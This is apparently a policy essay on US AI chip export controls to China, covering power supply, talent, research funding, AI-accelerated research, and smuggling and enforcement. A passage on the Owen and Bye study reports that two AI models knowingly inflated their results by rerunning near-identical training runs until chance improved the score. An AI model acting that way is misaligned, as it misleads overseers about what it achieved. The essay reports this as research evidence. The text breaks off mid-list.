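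With more American chips, Chinese companies could use some of those sites for training. Training doesn't require quick replies to users, so a remote site with cheap power can do it if it has suitable cooling and links between servers. Beijing was also most willing to admit H200s for training. Companies could then keep more of their chips in the east for inference. They would need engineers and some building work, but they wouldn't have to wait for new power plants.

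Chinese companies can also use their electricity to compensate for worse chips. In November 2025 China began offering subsidies of up to half the electricity bills of data centres that use domestic chips, partly because these chips use more power for the same work. The subsidies make the chips cheaper to run but don't help Huawei make more of them.

The American evidence is more mixed. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power, not processors. Brookings, which both companies help fund, cites these remarks in *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Elon Musk predicted in January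 2026 that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, except in China.

Others thought the industry would find enough power. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, made the same case on the Dwarkesh Podcast and expected chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML to be the tightest limit by 2030. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

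Chip prices support the second view. Nvidia was raising server prices in late 2026 and still had more demand than it could meet. A company without the power to run more chips has little reason to pay extra for them, though some may buy early for unfinished sites. America probably has both shortages, with some companies waiting for power and others for chips.

If American companies don't have enough electricity to run all their chips, selling some to China wouldn't reduce the computing power they can use, which supports the case for sales. But the shortage would also keep America from offsetting a large sale by adding chips of its own, so its lead in computing power would shrink faster.

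### Where AI researchers train and work

Skilled researchers design better models and find ways to train them with less computing power. An experienced researcher hired from abroad can start work within months of getting a visa. Training a doctoral student takes about five years, and reforming school mathematics takes even longer to produce researchers.

America depends heavily on foreign talent. Over 57 percent of its doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics are foreign-born, as are 46 percent of its master's candidates, Benjamin Jensen notes in CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth of these researchers, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in America, but 42 percent worked in America and 28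 percent in China. Three years earlier, 59 percent had worked in America and 11 percent in China.

MacroPolo's figures are four years old and count published papers, so they miss people who do secret work at companies. They still show that China has been keeping more of the researchers it trains. Graylin says about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, which is close to MacroPolo's figure.

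When a Chinese researcher stays in California, America gains a researcher and China loses one, whereas a new power station in one country doesn't reduce the other's power supply. Immigration could therefore affect the lead more than the number of people involved suggests, especially if it attracts the few who can direct a frontier project. The usual objection is that some foreign researchers might pass on secrets or later take their skills home.

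Washington has mostly made immigration harder. In May 2025 Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August, however, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. A company that pays a star researcher millions of dollars can afford the fee, but a university or a young start-up often can't.

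Jensen, writing just after the H20 ban in April 2025, wanted Congress to make it easier for foreign graduates to stay in the United States. Brookings and American Global Strategies also want America to attract more foreign talent. Washington has made little progress on this, although it could change visa rules faster than it could build a transmission line.

### Public money for research

Federal money has paid for much of the early work behind today's technology, including the internet and early AI research. Companies often avoid such work because it may fail or help their competitors as much as themselves. Federally funded research also trains the students whom companies later hire. Jensen calls for more federal research funding and for a national network of shared computers, because most student researchers and public universities lack the computing power of large technology companies.

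The shared network could produce results within a year or two of getting its chips. Basic research takes much longer, and nobody can predict which project will matter, so it does little to protect a lead over the next two years but could do a lot over the next twenty.

Trump's 2026 budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research in computing, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026 and gave the agency about $8.75 billion, a small reduction when supporters of a durable lead wanted a large increase. Nvidia now spends almost as much on research every four months, but it can choose work that improves its own products and keep the results private.

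### Whether investment and denial compete

Many people support both chip controls and a larger American power supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published the forecasts of what unrestricted H200 sales would do, has also studied how to build 5 GW computing clusters in America and recommends on-site power plants. Anthropic, an AI company that supports strict chip controls, expects American AI to need at least 50 GW of power by 2028 and wants the government to help supply it. Its *2028* (2026) argues that America and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

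The other side also accepts some controls. Townhall's *Winning the AI Race Requires Actually Competing* (2025), an opinion article by Mario Ottero of the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, says countries will win by building, but it supports keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. American Global Strategies would keep narrow controls on a few critical technologies.

Supporters of investment reply that arguments over chips use up politicians' limited time. Brookings says the focus on chips "distracts" from the power shortage. Graylin wants every dollar spent on denial to be matched by greater spending on preparing the country for AI. But even with enforcement, refusing a licence costs the Treasury little compared with a power plant or a research programme.

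Past policy gives little sign that chip export controls crowd out domestic work on power, talent and research. Congress approved $52 billion for semiconductors two months before BIS issued its first chip rule in 2022. In 2023 energy regulators changed the rules for connecting power plants to the grid, and BIS, a separate agency, tightened the chip controls a few months later. Permits, visas and research budgets have their own opponents, who would still oppose them if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

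Supporters of controls have a better argument about timing and scale. On the middle estimates used earlier, all the approved chips would increase China's computing power by 31 percent. To keep the same ratio, America would also have to grow by 31 percent, but from a much larger base, which means adding about 4.7 million H100 equivalents. At the H200's power use, that would require about 8 GW, compared with 1.5 GW for the chips in China, though newer chips would need less. It would also take roughly a fifth of Nvidia's yearly output.

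American companies are already building on that scale, but they would do so whether or not China bought H200s. Only investment that wouldn't otherwise happen can make up for a sale. A better grid could eventually lead to such investment, but a power plant that joins the queue for a grid connection today may not run until 2031.

Selling chips raises public money that denial gives up. If the 879,868 chips sold for $35,000 each, the 25 percent tariff would bring in about $7.7 billion, most of a year's budget for the National Science Foundation. However, no rule directs that money to research, and Congress could fund the same work from taxes or borrowing without giving China any chips. With a fixed budget, denial would leave less money to spend, but the loss would be small for a government that spends trillions.

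When chips are scarce, investment at home and denial support each other, because the new power plants and shared research computers need chips too.

Supporters of investment are right that allied goodwill is limited. Graylin argues that the controls have alienated chip companies in allied countries, whose markets have shrunk. Washington needs those countries' factories and machines and hopes to attract their engineers. But most of the lost goodwill comes from asking allies to restrict their own sales, especially of chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan give up little when the United States refuses to sell China the American H200.

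Chinese retaliation is a more serious risk to the building programme. China dominates the processing of rare earths, and American developers already wait years for gas turbines and power transformers, according to *America's AI future requires massive infrastructure investment*, a Washington Examiner article by the heads of two advocacy groups. Batteries make up more than a quarter of the capacity America planned to add in 2026, and the industry relies heavily on Chinese cells. If China responded to chip controls by withholding rare earths or battery cells, denial could slow the construction that both sides of the debate want. New suppliers would reduce this risk, but they would also take years to establish.

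The conflict over talent is easier to avoid. A government that sees China mainly as a security threat may turn away Chinese students for the same reason that it withholds chips. But while withholding chips helps preserve the lead by limiting what Chinese developers can do, sending a good researcher back to China shrinks it by giving those developers another person who can make the most of the chips they have.

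## Whether a delay of months is decisive

The most urgent argument for denial is that AI may soon speed up its own development. If it does, a country that is a few months ahead could gain a permanent lead over its rivals, and by selling them chips it could lose far more than those few months.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at some leading companies, but much less that this would make a national lead grow, or that a lead of months would let its holder dominate. A short lead can still help a country fix flaws in its software before attackers find them, or give developers time to make powerful systems safe.

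### The argument in four steps

People who make this argument often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals, perhaps permanently. They reason roughly like this:

1. AI will soon do much of the work of AI research.
2. The country with the best AI will then improve its models faster, so its lead will grow.
3. This takes a great deal of compute, which China can't get without American chips.
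4. Delaying China by a few months at the start could therefore decide who stays ahead.

Just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was about a factor of two behind American models developed a year earlier, so he thought it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train.

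Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get millions of chips, only America and its allies would have such AI for a while. He said it was unclear whether that lead would last, but thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China did get the chips and drew level, he feared it would then move ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

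Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls. His forecast about American chips has held up well, since OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. But China now has millions of chips too, with a middle estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, though many companies share them. Denial can no longer keep China below Amodei's threshold and can only affect how far China stays behind America.

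### What faster research does to a lead

If AI makes research five times faster, a country with a three-month lead can make 15 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the point where the speed-up began. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability had been rising by 14 points a year, so 15 months of progress would add 17.5 points. That is more than the 15-point gap between DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

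How the gap then changes depends on the rival. The table shows the gap a year after the rival reaches that point, assuming the leader keeps working at five times the ordinary pace.

| What the rival does | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up fivefold too | 15 | 3 |
| Speeds up only threefold, for lack of chips | 39 | 7.8 |
| Doesn't speed up | 63 | 12.6 |
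| Copies each advance after one month | 5 | 1 |

If the leader and a rival three months behind both start doing research five times faster, the rival stays three months behind, though each month now represents more progress. For the lead to compound, something has to keep the rival's research slower, and advocates of denial argue that a shortage of chips will. If the rival can copy the leader's advances quickly, the lead shrinks even though the leader is moving faster.

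### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which tests AI models and their risks. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

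The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. At twice the ordinary pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress. Across METR's full range, it is worth 3.3 to 8.7 months.

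In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers probably choose tasks that suit the agents, so these figures don't show how much of all research AI can do.

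Google DeepMind has given a less consistent account. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported in October that its overall progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it relied on measurements.

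AI does much worse when it has to run a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a way to improve an already trained model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had never seen this method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

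Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they did this knowingly. A person would therefore have to check everything they reported. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still couldn't match it, which suggests that they have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

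Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can work twice as fast with agents that still need supervision. A much larger speed-up would be harder with such agents. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can't run more than five times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

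### How far compute limits the speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, who wasn't involved in the Anthropic study, uses its result to estimate how much AI was helping researchers. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of earlier progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

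Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI has multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about 10, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

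By the same formula, if denial left a country with a quarter of its rival's compute but the same research labour, it would improve its algorithms half as fast. But AI agents can also do research, and they run on chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If AI did nearly all the research, compute would matter more than it does today, because a quarter of the compute would also mean a quarter of the labour, and progress would be a quarter as fast.

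All the approved chips together would give China 31 percent more compute. By Cotra's formula, that would speed up its algorithmic progress by 15 percent if its research labour stayed the same, or by 31 percent if its researchers were nearly all AI. Over a year, the speedup would add two to four months' worth of progress at the usual pace. The gain would be smaller if companies used many of the chips to serve customers.

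The chips would also let China train larger models immediately, which by the earlier calculation would shorten the American lead by 1.5 to 2.5 months. Faster research doesn't increase this one-time loss, so the claim that chip sales become more dangerous as AI improves depends mainly on how much the added chips speed up research.

Nobody knows how well the formula describes AI research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI ask how much faster progress would be with a million AIs that were each better than the best human researchers. They say the data and assumptions behind existing answers are shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments. The main uncertainty is whether each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement needs. If it does, progress keeps accelerating. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress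 slows again unless companies keep adding chips.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the evidence similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A trend based on one company and about a year of faster progress is a weak basis for such a precise forecast, but it justifies planning for the possibility.

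### Chip policy when the future is uncertain

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, has since co-written a Foreign Affairs article on what to do under this uncertainty, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026). It describes eight possible futures, which differ in whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or planning to imitate them later. For the four futures where China is racing, the article's advice on export controls is as follows.

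| Progress | Catching up | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them as far as enforcement allows |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Levels off | Hard | Still valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Levels off | Easy | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

Sullivan and Feldman's advice depends at least as much on how easy it is to catch up as on whether superintelligence is near. They point out that export controls can make catching up harder. They suggest that Washington plan for the future it thinks most likely, protect itself against the worst possible futures and prefer policies it can reverse.

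It isn't clear that China is racing as though a few months could decide the outcome. Its companies want the best models and the chips to train them, but Beijing has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland to protect its own chip industry. If it thought the next few months would be decisive, it would probably have let them in.

Mark MacCarthy used the same framework to defend looser controls in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026). He accepted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years away and only American chips could produce it. But he argued that larger models were bringing only modest gains, that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications. If so, strict controls would mainly make American companies lose their place in the world's biggest chip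 market.

MacCarthy's premise no longer holds, because AI progress didn't stall in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 154 in November 2025. By October 2026, two models had scored above 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic level. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities that matter for AI research were advancing quickly.

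MacCarthy's conclusion would have needed more support even if progress had stalled. Sullivan and Feldman think controls would still be valuable without superintelligence if American advances were hard to copy. MacCarthy's argument that Chinese companies had built highly capable models despite the controls is stronger than his forecast.

### Using a lead to dominate

Even a large lead in AI would give America a decisive strategic advantage only if the country turned better models into weapons, industry or political control before China caught up, and then stopped China from catching up later. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this, writing that if America reached superintelligence first, Washington would have to decide whether to try to prevent others from reaching it.

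Graylin argues that AI development is continuous, with no finish line that gives lasting control to whoever crosses it first. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. In his view, America's advantage in AI could disappear within weeks or months unless it were willing to use untested AI in an all-out first strike on China, and even a successful strike would bring devastating retaliation.

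A lead can keep growing without a finish line if the leader keeps improving faster, so the lack of one doesn't fully answer the compounding argument. Graylin's point about using the lead is harder to answer. America had a nuclear monopoly for four years, a long time by the standards of AI, and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Superintelligent AI might find ways to disarm an opponent without a war, but that is speculation.

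Another objection is that China could quickly copy American models, either by stealing their weights or by distilling them. Graylin notes that information about software is much harder to contain than nuclear material. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model. If China stole an automated AI researcher from America on the day the system was finished, America could still run about five times as many copies, based on the middle estimate of each country's compute. Imitation weakens the case for relying on better models, but it makes a lead in chips more important as long as China can't make enough chips of its own.

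Seeking dominance could also provoke conflict, because a Chinese government that believed America was months from permanent control would have strong reasons to steal models, sabotage data centres or threaten war. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if America reached superintelligence first, China would start racing "overnight", even if it hadn't been racing before. They think the two countries might agree to limit development while working on safety, but that the deal would be fragile because each side could gain by secretly breaking it.

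Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his view, America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects the hares, which are practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and other countries. The comparison works only if America can't build superintelligence without China, which supporters of denial dispute. But the practical uses have real value, and a country that put all its resources into superintelligence could lose markets in the meantime.

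### Military and cyber advantages

Even a brief lead is useful in war or espionage if a country has it when it needs it. Hacking is the clearest case, because a better model can find a flaw in a bank's or power company's software before the other side knows about it. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Since the leading open models are Chinese, American companies have roughly half a year to find and fix flaws with their best models before attackers have equally good tools.

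Graylin thinks such advantages are brief. Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its hacking skills in the spring of 2026, but new benchmarks soon suggested that OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 was about as good. This shows how quickly one American company can match another, but it is weaker evidence about China. Public release is a bigger threat to an American advantage, because Chinese hackers may be able to use an American model before a Chinese developer has built an equal one.

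Armed forces adopt AI more slowly. According to Graylin, approving a model for secret American military work can take over 12 months, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face much shorter delays. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, but China's army can approve one in three months while America's takes twelve. China would then put a model of the same quality into service two months earlier. For military uses like these, faster testing could gain America more time than blocking the approved H200s.

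Compute still matters after a model is approved. An army that wants thousands of AI agents to search satellite images or plan supplies needs chips to run them, even if the model is old. At that scale, it would have to compete with Chinese companies for chips.

### Time for safety

A country can also use its lead to slow down. If America is six months ahead, its developers could in principle delay a dangerous model by up to six months to test it and fix its faults without falling behind China. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about the dangers of faster progress and called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily.

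On this view, denial makes sense even for someone who thinks dominance is impossible or undesirable. It also looks less threatening to China, since America would be using the time to reduce a danger that both countries face. But a country that uses three months of its lead for safety can't use them for anything else. Denial helps with safety only if developers slow down, and some may use the larger lead to go faster.

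Competition within America is the biggest obstacle to using a lead over China for safety. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, while newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. A company that paused for three months would lose ground to American rivals long before a Chinese company overtook it. Keeping chips from China therefore creates time for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together, which would probably require a law or a binding agreement between them.

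### Short and long timelines

The best chip policy depends partly on when AI might transform research and warfare. Many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving with more computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.

If the critical period comes in the next two or three years, denial looks better. Huawei won't be able to make enough good chips by then, so American chips would be a large part of any Chinese expansion. New power plants and research grants would come too late to compensate for the sales. America would also have little use for Chinese customers' loyalty in the 2030s if the contest were already over.

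If it takes fifteen years, the race will be the marathon that Michael Horowitz described. Most chips sold today will be obsolete before they matter much, and China will have had time to build its own industry. A steady income, good universities and customers around the world will count for more.

Denial may also use up influence that America will want later. Graylin argues that as the two countries' technologies separate, China will depend less on America, and Washington will have less leverage in future negotiations. If America keeps selling chips, it could threaten to stop at a more important moment, perhaps to win an agreement on AI safety, but it cannot make that threat if it has already stopped.

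A simple calculation shows how to weigh these risks. Let D be the value of denial if the timeline is short, V the value of the leverage it would cost if the timeline is long, and p the chance of a short timeline. Denial is the better bet if:

p > V / (V + D)

If denial is worth four times as much as the leverage, then p, the probability of a short timeline, must exceed 20 percent for denial to be the better choice. But Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway. If continued sales had only a one in four chance of preserving the leverage, the leverage's expected value would fall to a quarter and the threshold to about 6 percent. If smuggling and renting also halved the value of denial, the threshold would rise to 11 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that one can think a short timeline unlikely and still favour denial.

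In theory, Washington could sell chips now and stop just before the critical period. China would keep the chips it had bought, but the world's computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so their share of the total would fall by about 70 percent within a year. That makes a late cut-off more useful than it first appears.

It is difficult to know when to act. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI's research abilities were improving and becoming harder to measure. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models from mid-July might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR reached this view almost four months later, despite having unusual access to Anthropic's data. Officials waiting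 for a clear signal to stop selling chips could easily be as late, and if research were by then running five times faster, those four months would bring as much progress as twenty months at the earlier pace.

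## How well exports can be policed

Smugglers had probably brought chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025. On middle estimates, smuggling alone has shortened the American lead in compute by one to two months, and Chinese buyers have paid heavily for the chips. Chinese companies rented even more computing power abroad, but American rules allowed most of that renting until November 2026, so it is weak evidence for the common objection that nobody can enforce denial.

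### How many chips were smuggled

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On the median estimate, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It started the first with allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It lowered that figure to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It based the second estimate on the number of dealers in China and how much each one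 sold.

| Basis of the estimate | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The biggest unknown in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Halving the assumed share would double the estimate.

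Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on court cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest alleged smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100e. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the lowest smuggling estimates.

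C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found detailed records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million. It also found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. These records show that restricted chips get through, but they cover less than 1 percent of the value that the larger estimates imply.

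Epoch AI's median estimate is about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China bought legally before the 2025 ban, and about ten times that of the licensed chips Nvidia had sold by late October 2026. It amounts to a third of the compute physically in China, or a little over a fifth if the total includes the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, but only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

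Smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 H100e to 480,000. Part of the increase came from a shift to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and part may have come from the H20 ban. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of chips reached China illegally during the three months of the ban, and demand on the unofficial market seemed to fall when Washington lifted it. Legal sales can therefore replace some smuggling, although an H200 is a poor substitute for a Blackwell.

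### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and neither had led to a conviction when Epoch compiled the list.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department has charged several people who worked there, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary. Prosecutors allege that the intermediary couldn't have used so many itself and sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. The indictment doesn't charge Supermicro itself, and the defendants are presumed innocent. To allow for the uncertainty, Epoch AI counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

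Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but the inventory gap isn't evidence of where they went. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. It has since hired outside lawyers to investigate and says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

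Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. The authorities questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and withheld her passport. They suspected she had played down her role at the company, but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him 11 days later. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had never given her confidential information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the important question was whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance".

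Cases that ended in a guilty plea have been much smaller. For example, the plea deal in a case against a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

### The agency that enforces the rules

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2024 and fewer than 600 employees. Congress has since raised the budget to about $235 million. Besides chips, the agency has to license and police exports of many goods with military uses, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times the agency's yearly budget.

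BIS gets little help inside China, where selling a chip that America restricts isn't a crime. It has to stop a shipment before it arrives, or punish the people involved if they come within reach of a court in America or a friendly country.

More money for BIS would probably help, because a few large sellers seem to handle much of the trade. BIS can't inspect every server, but it can visit the customers who order tens of thousands of chips. The extra money needed would be small by the industry's standards. The tariff on licensed chips may have raised more than twice BIS's yearly budget in a single quarter.

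### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

Some chips reached Chinese companies abroad because sellers were unsure what the rules required. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, companies asked whether the licence requirement still applied, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

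BIS responded on May 31, 2026, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, with guidance confirming that companies "must continue to obtain an export license". The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this added nothing to the 2023 requirement. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials argued privately over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to sell Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

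The guidance leaves companies that sold chips during that period at legal risk, though they could argue in their defence that the government itself had seemed confused. It also leaves unclear what should happen to chips that subsidiaries already have. The test depends on who owns the buyer, so it doesn't cover a Malaysian or Japanese company that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers.

This was more a drafting failure than a policing failure. The US government could easily have prevented it by publishing the same notice a year earlier.

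### Renting chips in other countries

BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import Blackwell chips could therefore legally use thousands of them in Malaysia. Moonshot is among the developers that came to depend on overseas data centres.

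The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips by regulating the chips that go into data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

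"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, at one site or across several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores 15,832, so:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H200s

The limit for Nvidia's faster B300 is about 220 chips. Both limits are far too low for training a frontier model, so a Chinese company that wanted to train one would have to rent from a provider with a licence. A small firm could still rent enough chips for modest experiments or to serve some customers.

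Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a cloud company, which needs a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

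The rule leaves several ways for Chinese companies to keep renting:

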